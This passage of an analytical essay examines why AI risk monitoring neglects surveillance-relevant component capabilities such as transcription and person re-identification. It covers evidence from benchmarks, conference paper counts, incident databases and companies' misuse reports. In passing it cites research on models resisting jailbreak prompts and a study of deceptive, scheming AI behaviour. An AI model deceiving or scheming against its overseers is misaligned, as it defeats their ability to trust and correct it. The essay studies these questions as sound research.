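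*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mapped 40 benchmarks for AI systems that act on their own and found that most categories of risk now had dedicated tests. But the tests covered less than their number suggested. For example, all nine benchmarks for groups of agents confined the agents to artificial environments with limited tools.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) found that studies of how much AI helps people do harm often had too few participants or no control group. They propose dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. Performance can mean items processed per minute as well as accuracy, so this ratio could show a gain in speed that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

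### The assumption of early warning

Safety frameworks generally depend on evaluators anticipating dangerous abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the underlying assumption that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear first. For instance, a model that could break into a bank's network unaided would presumably have managed parts of the attack earlier. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks explicitly relied on a safety buffer between precursor and dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's did so implicitly.

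Testing for a precursor works only if the precursor exists and evaluators know what to measure and measure it in time. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group deeply worried about advanced AI, explain how this can fail. The dangerous ability may arrive between two scheduled tests, a single advance may produce it and its precursor together, or evaluators may never have imagined the threat.

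A test can also miss an ability that the model already has. In one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of flaws of a certain type. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts.

The assumption is even harder to defend for component capabilities. A test that measures only ability would not detect a fall in price like that of GPS tracking, and a test of one model would not show what several can do together, as on the Malian interception platform.

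The assumption is most reasonable when a harmful operation requires the ability, the ability improves gradually, and someone repeats the test. For example, if a phone-tapping service has no listeners who speak a minority language, a falling error rate for machine transcription of that language would be a useful warning, but only if someone measured and published it.

### Whether one general score would do

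If AI abilities rise together, monitors could track one general score and infer the rest, which would take much less work than maintaining hundreds of component tests. There is good evidence that many abilities do rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests and found that a single weighted sum captured 71 percent of the variation among the models. They then compared this general score with scores on safety benchmarks, because they suspected that developers could pass off ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. Knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons correlated strongly with general ability, at 0.81 to 0.88.

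Scores on some safety benchmarks did not follow the general score. More capable models tended to be somewhat worse at resisting prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, and they were hardly better at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct. But neither is a component capability in the sense used here, so these results do little to weaken the case for a single score.

Studies of newer models found much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) ran a more demanding test on 96 configurations of recent models, predicting scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step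 work from 11 other benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77 percent of the variation, and using three separate factors raised that only to 81 percent.

A monitor who knows a new model's general score can therefore estimate its knowledge of chemistry fairly well. It is much less clear that this works for component capabilities, because the correlations come from popular tests that have been run on many models. Zhu left the only benchmark involving images out of his main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Many components also run on specialized software, such as OpenAI's Whisper for transcription, that cannot be tested on general benchmarks.

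An average can also be too imprecise to show whether a tool has just become good enough for a particular job. An average that explains 77 percent of the variation among models still has a typical error of almost half a standard deviation, which is accurate enough only to rank the models roughly.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. In a larger set of benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the main component captured only about half the variation in scores. A weaker second component separated models that were good at acting on a computer from those that were better at vision and mathematics. Claude models dominated the first group, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.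 Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a general score will predict an ability only as long as developers keep working on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what they can do.

*Humanity's First Exam* provides the clearest evidence that models' abilities are uneven. It has 544 questions, some in text and some with images, that most people can answer in a minute or two. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models and found that errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. People found the vision questions easiest and had most trouble with mathematics and symbols, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored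 97.5 and 98.3 percent on the families of mathematics questions, but 69.9 and 90.2 percent on vision. A monitor who had seen only the mathematics scores would have had no reason to expect a 20-point gap in vision.

The 73 percent figure does not estimate how often models misread pictures in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that some model had failed, and 58 percent of the questions included images. A language model also assigned the causes of error, although a second one produced almost the same share. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also traced 53 percent of failures on visual puzzles to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests 21 visual abilities separately, GPT-6 Astra had the best score outright in 11, while a Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 Max, led in five.

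A general score is still a fair guide to which models are better at interpreting images, though it is a poor measure of how well they do it. Models that did well overall in *Humanity's First Exam* usually did well on its vision questions too, and the gap between text and images was only eight points for the best model. But a monitor relying on a general score could have expected trouble too early from an ability that depends on reading photographs, and could just as easily be warned too late about transcription by a specialized program.

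Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a method that could show, for one harm at a time, whether general benchmark scores are enough. Researchers would measure how much older models helped people with a task, work out which public benchmark scores predicted that help, and use the resulting formula to estimate how much new models would help, with human trials as spot checks. If general scores alone predicted how much faster people could match records to names, monitors would not need a separate test of matching. To find out, somebody would first have to build that test and run it on several generations of models.

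## How research prestige directs attention

Someone has to choose to build tests for component capabilities, and researchers tend to choose work that brings them publications, citations and jobs. If component capabilities offer little of that, researchers may neglect them. This explanation could apply to the people who build AI capabilities, the people who study the risks, or both. It plainly does not apply to the people who build AI for surveillance tasks.

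### Who builds surveillance abilities

The most careful count of computer vision research that deals with watching people is *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images and video. The researchers started with more than 100 million publications, merged from six academic databases. They used one language model to identify the computer vision papers and another to extract the names of research tasks from titles and abstracts. The second model was trained on data from Papers With Code, a website that tracks AI benchmarks.

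For 2019 alone, this second model produced more than a million task names, most of them in fewer than ten papers. The researchers therefore reviewed the hundred most common tasks by hand, looked for fast-growing ones as well, and settled on six that a state could use to watch its population:

- face recognition
- person re-identification, which here means recognizing the same person in footage from different cameras or times
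- action recognition
- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

With synonyms and subtasks, the list came to 39 search terms.

Of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers published from 2015 to 2019, about 14,000, or 5.5 percent, addressed at least one of the six surveillance tasks. That share stayed fairly stable as the field grew. Papers on person re-identification increased much faster, from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, or about 41 percent a year. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 56 percent of those papers. Even at 5.5 percent of papers, surveillance was the most common application among the hundred leading tasks. Most of the other tasks were general-purpose, such as object detection.

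The count omits Chinese-language research because both models read only English. It also omits classified work and research that companies keep private. Acharya and colleagues excluded general-purpose tasks, even though progress on these can improve surveillance. The most cited re-identification paper of 2019 tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket, and its results suggested that better general methods of training neural networks had contributed more than anything specific to re-identification. On the other hand, the search terms included "person detection" and "face detection," which only establish that somebody is in the image. Even with broad terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" added, the total would have stayed under 7 percent.

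A later study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford University, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and colleagues, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), found a much higher figure. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), they analyzed more than 19,000 papers from a long-running computer vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The team also annotated a random sample by hand, consisting of 100 papers and 100 patents citing them, Kalluri told 404 Media for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. In that sample, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.

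The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, not their share, so some of it may reflect the growth of the field. The 90 percent figure comes from a sample of 100, but the sampling error of about six points either way is too small to explain the gap from CSET's 5.5 percent. The two teams counted different things. Acharya and colleagues looked for six named tasks, while Kalluri and colleagues included any extraction of data about human bodies, activities or spaces such as homes and streets, which would presumably cover software that keeps a driverless car from hitting pedestrians. The Nature figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much research is intended for surveillance, but a reasonable estimate of how much surveillance agencies might be able to use.

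CSET's figure is probably too low, however, because papers often refer to people as "objects," as Kalluri and colleagues found. Birhane said in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) that the word has become an umbrella term that is often synonymous with "people." CSET classed object detection as general-purpose, so it would not count a paper about following passengers through a railway station if the paper called them "objects" and named none of the six tasks. Researchers may use the word innocently, because the same program can follow cars, dogs and people, but this usage makes risky research hard to find by keyword.

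Even on the lower estimate, computer vision researchers were publishing thousands of papers a year on surveillance tasks. Neither study covers speech, but engineers have also given speech recognition plenty of attention. If prestige explains why monitors overlook these abilities, it must do so by affecting what risk researchers pay attention to.

### What risk researchers study

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The models classed 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics. Safety rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Three topics made up 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings), red teaming, and training models to behave as intended.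 Only 27 papers in the six years had surveillance and policing as their main topic, all classed as ethics.

By comparison, CSET found almost 600 papers on person re-identification in 2019 alone. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because CSET searched a far larger collection, and Silva's ten conferences do not include the specialist ones on computer vision, speech or computer security. Surveillance is also absent from the safety group partly because Silva assigned harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy to ethics, and reserved safety for the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which also sorts the literature, puts privacy under ethics too. However, reclassifying these harms as safety issues would not produce more papers on surveillance.

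Another 949 of the ethics papers were mainly about privacy, which might seem to fill the gap. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, examined what privacy researchers study. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight machine learning, language and security conferences between 2016 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 sort them by the kind of exposure each paper addressed:

| Kind of exposure | Share of papers |
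|---|---|
| A model reveals its training data | 48.4% |
| A user's own data leaks from, or is misused by, the company holding it | 43.6% |
| A model infers facts about someone, including where a photograph was taken | 5.8% |
| An AI agent leaks data it is working with | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public information about a person | 0.2% |

The last row, which is close to what worried Amodei in his dispute with the Defense Department, amounts to two or three papers in ten years. The true share could be several times higher, because GPT-4.1's classifications matched a human expert's on 96 percent of a 50-paper sample, and a 4 percent error rate across the collection would mean about 50 misfiled papers. Mireshghallah and Li also excluded older statistical methods, which may have left out some research on linking records. Only a much larger error would change the broader result that more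 than nine papers in ten concern data leaking from AI systems and few concern people using AI to find things out about others.

Even researchers looking for neglected risks tend to pass over surveillance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, and found that companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for terms about risks after release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The search covered eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, but not surveillance.

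In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) wrote about a different neglected risk, the loss of skills and the addiction that may come from relying on chatbots. Among some 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found more than 2,000 on safety but only 10 on harm to cognition or mental health. Their list of topics, which they acknowledged was incomplete, ranged from toxic language to nuclear weapons and also left out surveillance.

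All these counts rest on titles and abstracts or on keyword searches, so they may miss papers that discuss surveillance only in the body. The evidence supports the claim that risk researchers covered surveillance thinly, but not that they were unaware of it, and some clearly did notice. CSET's work is itself risk research, and the group also published a separate study of re-identification and speaker recognition.

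### Signs that prestige matters

In 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and East and West Africa who were applying AI to problems such as cancer detection, landslides and suicide prevention. They concluded in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021) that collecting and checking data is often the least rewarded part of AI work, and that practitioners regard it as merely operational compared with the "lionized" work of building new models.

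This had practical consequences. Of those interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade," in which a problem with the data causes worse problems later. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and the people interviewed were building systems rather than monitoring risks. The findings apply to monitoring only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Tracking a component capability requires collecting recordings in many dialects, running the same test every few months and noting what each case cost. This resembles the data work that practitioners held in low esteem, and a fifth run of an old test is hard to present as a discovery.

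Famous problems are at the other extreme. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major open problems but argue that companies' push to solve them "as a benchmark" harms the subject. Such problems used to be landmarks because solving one was a certain sign of new insight. The medallists call a solution only a proxy for understanding, and complain that announcements are often rushed, without properly explaining the methods or crediting earlier work.

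*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the statement appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would not age well. He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians may need to work together to interpret an AI proof, as they do with some human ones. This is a fair answer to the fear that understanding will be lost, but it does not contradict the medallists' observation that companies are using famous problems as showpieces.

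Solving a famous problem is a good way to impress the public, because everybody knows the problem is hard, a correct proof shows it has been solved, and newspapers will report it. A company that cut its word error rate for a regional dialect from 30 to 15 percent could not expect the same attention, although the improvement might matter a great deal to a phone-tapping service. However, the medallists are defending their own profession, and their statement is about what AI companies do to impress the public. It does not show that a company would otherwise have spent the money on testing components, or that safety researchers choose their topics in the same way.

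Citations offer a rough check on whether work on neglected topics is penalized. In the collection that Strauss and colleagues assembled, papers on the eight areas of risk after release made up 6 percent of the universities' papers and 6 percent of their citations. For the companies, both figures were 4 percent. On average, other researchers cited these papers about as often as the rest, which counts somewhat against the view that such topics go unrewarded. The check is weak because many of the papers were not about risk. Only 18 percent of those on finance and 26 percent of those on medicine counted as safety research, and the others may have earned most of the citations. A better test would compare papers on the risks of component capabilities with other safety papers from the same conferences and years.

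### Rival explanations

Money is an obvious alternative explanation to prestige. Shops and police forces have reasons to pay for software that follows people from camera to camera, while the market for warnings about it is presumably small. Companies also have reasons not to publicize harm done with their own products, and their choices are influential, since their papers in the collection averaged 78 citations, against 22 for papers from universities. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that companies prioritize risks that the law requires them to address, such as discrimination and illegal content.

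If commercial interest were the main cause, however, universities should study the neglected risks much more than companies do, and the difference between 6 and 4 percent is modest. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer a plausible explanation, which is that academics follow the companies' agenda because the companies have the computing power and hire away the talent. But they state that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

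Lack of data explains some of the gap. Only companies can see what customers ask their models to do, and 0.8 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count drew on deployed systems. Outsiders therefore struggle to study how often people use a component for harm. But they can use their own recordings and pictures to test whether a model can transcribe a phone call or work out where a photo was taken, so lack of data explains the missing evidence of misuse much better than it explains the missing tests.

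Tractability, meaning how readily a problem yields to the methods researchers have, is in my reading of the privacy figures the strongest rival.

Mireshghallah and Li attribute the dominance of two topics to established communities built around particular techniques. One such technique is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. Another is federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. A researcher who joins one of these communities can use its existing definitions and methods, and has reviewers who understand the work.

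Component capabilities are easier to measure than many safety problems, since transcription can be scored by word error rate and a guessed location by its distance from the true one. But researchers lack a remedy. Someone who shows that a model leaks its training data can propose a better way to train it, but there is no comparable fix for a model that can locate holiday photographs, because the same skill helps both tourists and stalkers. Conferences that favor new methods will therefore favor research on leaks. This preference is hard to separate from prestige, since researchers earn much of their admiration by solving problems. The pattern varies by field. The three least studied kinds of exposure accounted for 4.4 percent of privacy papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4 percent at security conferences and 20 percent at language conferences.

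Finally, many people sincerely believe that catastrophic risks matter more. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." This is a coherent reason to put extinction first for anyone who thinks it is a serious possibility. It is a weaker reason to ignore other risks, because a small team might need only a few weeks to test whether a model can identify where a photo was taken. The best reply is that few people can design good tests, so even a few weeks would take time from work on extinction risks.

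This belief may better explain what developers' safety policies cover than what researchers publish. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deceptive models or keeping control of untrusted models. That figure understates the influence of concern about catastrophic risk, since many researchers study interpretability or training methods because they fear losing control of AI, and companies publish many dangerous-capability tests outside conferences. Still, the leading conferences published only 11 papers in six years on dangerous-capability testing, which the policies depend on.

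## How news coverage and incident records miss components

The best-known public records of AI harm depend heavily on journalists, who can report a harm as an AI story only if somebody has noticed it and connected it to AI. These records include the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which collects "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies." Their reliance on journalists limits how well they can correct for what researchers prefer to study. If surveillance software were ruining thousands of lives, many of the cases could be missing from these records because nobody had connected them to AI.

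### From a harm to a database entry

The AI Incident Database began with Google searches. According to its website, the first compilers opened promising links in the top three pages of results and left out anything hypothetical or harmless. Anybody can now submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time.

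The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between them, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To test the causal link, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

Asking whether a harm would have happened without the AI works better for a car crash than for a component capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security service used to arrest 600 critics a year and that transcription software raises the total to 1,000. The software causes 400 of those arrests, but if nobody can tell which 400, each arrest has a 60 percent chance of having happened anyway. An editor who applied the test to one arrest at a time would therefore reject all 1,000. Editors normally file a study of such a pattern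 as an "issue," not an incident. They can record a whole operation as one incident if a source describes it as a bounded episode, but the surveillance program then counts only once, the same as a single car crash.

Editors label each incident with the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Their list of preferred terms includes several for deepfakes and cloned voices but none for transcription, geolocation or record matching. This omission means little by itself, because editors can add terms and the list also lacks face recognition, even though the database has records of wrongful arrests that resulted from it.

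Researchers who analyze the databases often simplify the records further. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigned each incident one main failure, the one closest to the harm, and left out the rest of the chain that led to it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. It linked each incident to the AI system's provider and deployer, but not to suppliers of components such as a general-purpose model. Adding those suppliers did not change its results, but a ranking made this way could easily omit a component's supplier.

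The OECD's monitor uses only news and is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by the event they cover. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Two OpenAI models sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Another model writes the summary and labels the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country.

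The OECD counts an event as an incident even if AI led to the harm only indirectly, which should help it include harms that involve components. But if a story about arrests after wiretapping does not mention AI, Event Registry may not tag it, and then no model will process it. The system also gathers articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, but journalists may need months to discover that software picked out the people who were arrested. The OECD plans to add court rulings and public submissions as sources.

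AIAAIC started in 2019 as a private project on AI's reputational risks, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can propose an entry, and reviewers check it against a user guide. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in secrecy that contributed to a controversy or backlash. A secret use of AI that has not yet caused controversy is therefore a poor candidate for inclusion.

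The OECD's monitor relies completely on the news, while the AIID and AIAAIC draw on it for most of their material, as Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). This reliance affects how often each country appears. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 AIAAIC incidents in the United States and 53 in China. China probably has more than an eighth as many AI harms as the United States, given how widely its police use surveillance technology and how little its press can report about them.

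### What a count of incidents leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. They observe that the biases at these stages multiply. With the last four stages combined into one, the chance that a harm enters the database is

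P(recorded) = P(detected) × P(AI identified as a cause) × P(reported)

where each chance applies only to cases that passed the stage before. The table compares two invented kinds of harm. In one, somebody circulates a fake video of a school principal. In the other, a security service searches transcripts of tapped calls and quietly has a critic turned down for a job.

| | Fake video | Tapped calls |
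|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody detects the harm | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that somebody identifies AI as a cause | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a report reaches the database | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being recorded | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Actual cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected entries | 36 | 20 |

A fake video is 180 times as likely to enter the database as a case of call tapping. Ranking the two by number of entries would put fake videos first, although call tapping hurt a hundred times as many people. Call tapping would have to be 180 times as common as fake videos to have as many entries. If call tapping had 500 victims, there would be a 37 percent chance that the database contained none of them.

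An analyst could divide each count by the chance that a case is recorded, but nobody knows those chances well. If each of the three probabilities could be half or double its estimate, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction, and the 20 entries could represent anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 cases.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare one period with the next, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. This works until people start to notice a technology, which changes the bias. If journalists learn to ask whether police used transcription software, and this raises the chance of identifying AI from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of entries will double even if harm does not increase.

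Their study of chatbots and suicide shows that incident counts can differ greatly from actual harm, even on a subject that newspapers cover heavily. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, the researchers estimated that the number of such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot responded badly fell by almost half. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but they differ so much from the database counts that a large gap would remain even if they were well off.

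Fraud statistics give a rough idea of how many cases drop out at the early stages. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Some 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If all 62,000 cases involved AI, at most one in 14 of the people who complained about them mentioned it. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about three victims in a thousand would file a complaint that mentions AI, before any journalist or editor decides what to cover. This share would be higher if fewer of the frauds used AI. The AIID had 21 matching incidents for that year, though some covered many victims.

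### What the news covers

News coverage affects monitors directly as well as through the databases. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in banks, government, universities and elsewhere, and found that they kept up through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches.

Little AI news is about harm. The OECD's monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many are incidents or hazards, 10 and 30, so between 1 and 3 percent involve harm or the threat of it. According to the monitor's home page, OECD's *AIM*, incidents have been getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news.

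*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behavior by AI systems, argues that news-based databases favor incidents that are novel or emotive, tell a human story, or involve measurable harm such as a death. The study presents this as a reasonable assumption, not a measurement, but the contents of the AIID are consistent with it. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35 percent of them, and Tesla crashes were among the most common types, with 41 incidents. However, large companies also have the most users, so they would cause many incidents even if reporters treated every company alike. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the coverage of each ability with an independent estimate of its harm.

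Critics of AI coverage complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms happening now. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) agreed, and one said that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but do not necessarily show where the greatest risk lies. If the critics are right, coverage probably overlooks unglamorous components more than most other sources of risk.

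In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasized its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones, and they stayed alert to present dangers even after reading the headlines about catastrophe. Hoes concluded in a university statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

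This is good evidence against crowding out among the public, because the experiments were large and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than an editor can print two stories in the same space or a small team can run two sets of tests in the same month. Headlines about immediate harms also differ from headlines about components, since a person who worries about biased algorithms may never have thought about what a police force could do with cheap transcripts. The claim that dramatic risks take attention from components can therefore hold only for newsrooms and monitors with limited time, which these experiments did not test.

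### What companies report about misuse

An AI company can see harmful use without waiting for a victim to complain. When an account asks a model to write propaganda, the company knows that AI is involved, so the first two chances in the formula can be much higher for the company than for a journalist. This is why companies' misuse reports include routine work such as translation, drafting and social media monitoring, which would rarely make the news by itself.

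Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, includes the Chinese operation that turned foreign news into government briefings. Such accounts can also show which step holds an operation back. If a propaganda team used a chatbot to write hundreds of articles a week but persuaded outlets to publish only a few, an analyst who read about it would know that publication was the bottleneck. A test of how persuasively the chatbot writes would not reveal this.

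Company data on hacking also show mostly routine use. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI and Google reported in 2024 that attackers were using their models mainly to save effort rather than to do anything new. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches used Anthropic's records of 793 users who had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user asked for help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few asked about 40 or more. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was still to automate and scale up well-known methods. These counts are better evidence of typical use than Anthropic's case studies, which were hand-picked.

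Even a complete count would cover only one company's customers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that models with openly available weights are harder to monitor. A cloud company can still collect data about the use of such a model on its rented servers, but when people run the model on their own computers, the data are scattered among many small users and hard to collect at scale. OpenAI's transcription model Whisper is openly available, so a security service can run it on its own machines without OpenAI seeing any of the use. The Malian interception platform likewise used models on local machines for its daily work.

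This blind spot is especially serious for components. A small local model is most likely to be good enough for simple, repetitive tasks, and a secretive customer has every reason to move those tasks to one. Misuse reports will therefore probably overstate the role of the leading companies' models, and will miss an ability once it needs so little computing power that it can run anywhere. Stein and colleagues add that companies have limited incentives to publish what they find. An analysis of all usage logs would at least avoid relying on hand-picked cases.

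### Why deepfakes and face recognition became visible

Deepfakes and face recognition have both received heavy coverage, which is evidence against the theory that the press ignores capabilities simply because they are components. A deepfake, meaning AI-generated media that convincingly imitates a real person, is one step in a fraud or a harassment campaign, and face recognition is one step in finding a suspect. Yet the OECD uses "facial recognition" as one of its search concepts, and Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents of attempted or successful scams in the AIID, nearly all involving deepfakes.

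In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police never recovered the images, but parents organized, the school and the local council responded, legislators took up the issue and British newspapers covered it. Richards and colleagues suggest that in such cases people's powerlessness, with no way to seek redress, helps to mobilize a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 percent of the database's incidents, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes. But such cases were about three times as common among incidents with recorded responses.

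Powerlessness cannot be the whole explanation, because people must know about a harm before they can respond to it. Deepfakes are easier to notice and report than transcripts because the AI's output itself hurts the victim. She can see it, recognize it as fake and show it to a reporter. Many deepfake victims are also famous, or are children with determined parents.

Face recognition became visible through its mistakes. A man wrongly arrested has an alibi and a lawyer, and the police may have to reveal in court how they found him. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented 10 such arrests in eight states through 2024, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 face recognition searches by April 2023, and state and local police, who run most searches, keep no systematic count. When the software correctly identifies somebody at a peaceful protest,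 no mistaken arrest brings the search to light. The record is therefore a much better guide to how often face recognition fails than to what a government can do with it when it works.

The same distinction should apply to other components. A patient or doctor may notice when transcription software invents words in medical notes, but only the security service sees an accurate transcript of a dissident's calls. Victims also don't see software matching records about them or working out where a photograph was taken, although chatbots' skill at the latter drew a burst of attention in 2025, when anyone could try it.

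A few persistent people can also draw attention to an obscure, unglamorous component. The AIID contained seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one, a Black man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. Richards and colleagues suspect that gunshot detection appears so often because a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the reports.

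But heavy coverage has not produced good measurements. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether wrongful arrests from face recognition and losses from deepfake investment scams were rising faster than people's exposure to the technology. They labeled both "unclassifiable" because nobody knows how many arrests begin with a face match or how many deepfake scams people receive.

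## How severity and novelty thresholds exclude components

An AI developer's safety framework commits the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back only for the dangers the framework lists. A capability can therefore be well tested and heavily covered in the press without anyone having to act on the results. The listing criteria largely determine which test results have consequences. Typically, the harm must be very large, and AI must make it newly possible. The size requirement excludes far more component capabilities than the novelty requirement.

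### How a concern becomes a tracked category

OpenAI and Meta are unusual in publishing criteria for which risks they cover, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which drew partly on Meta's policy, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.
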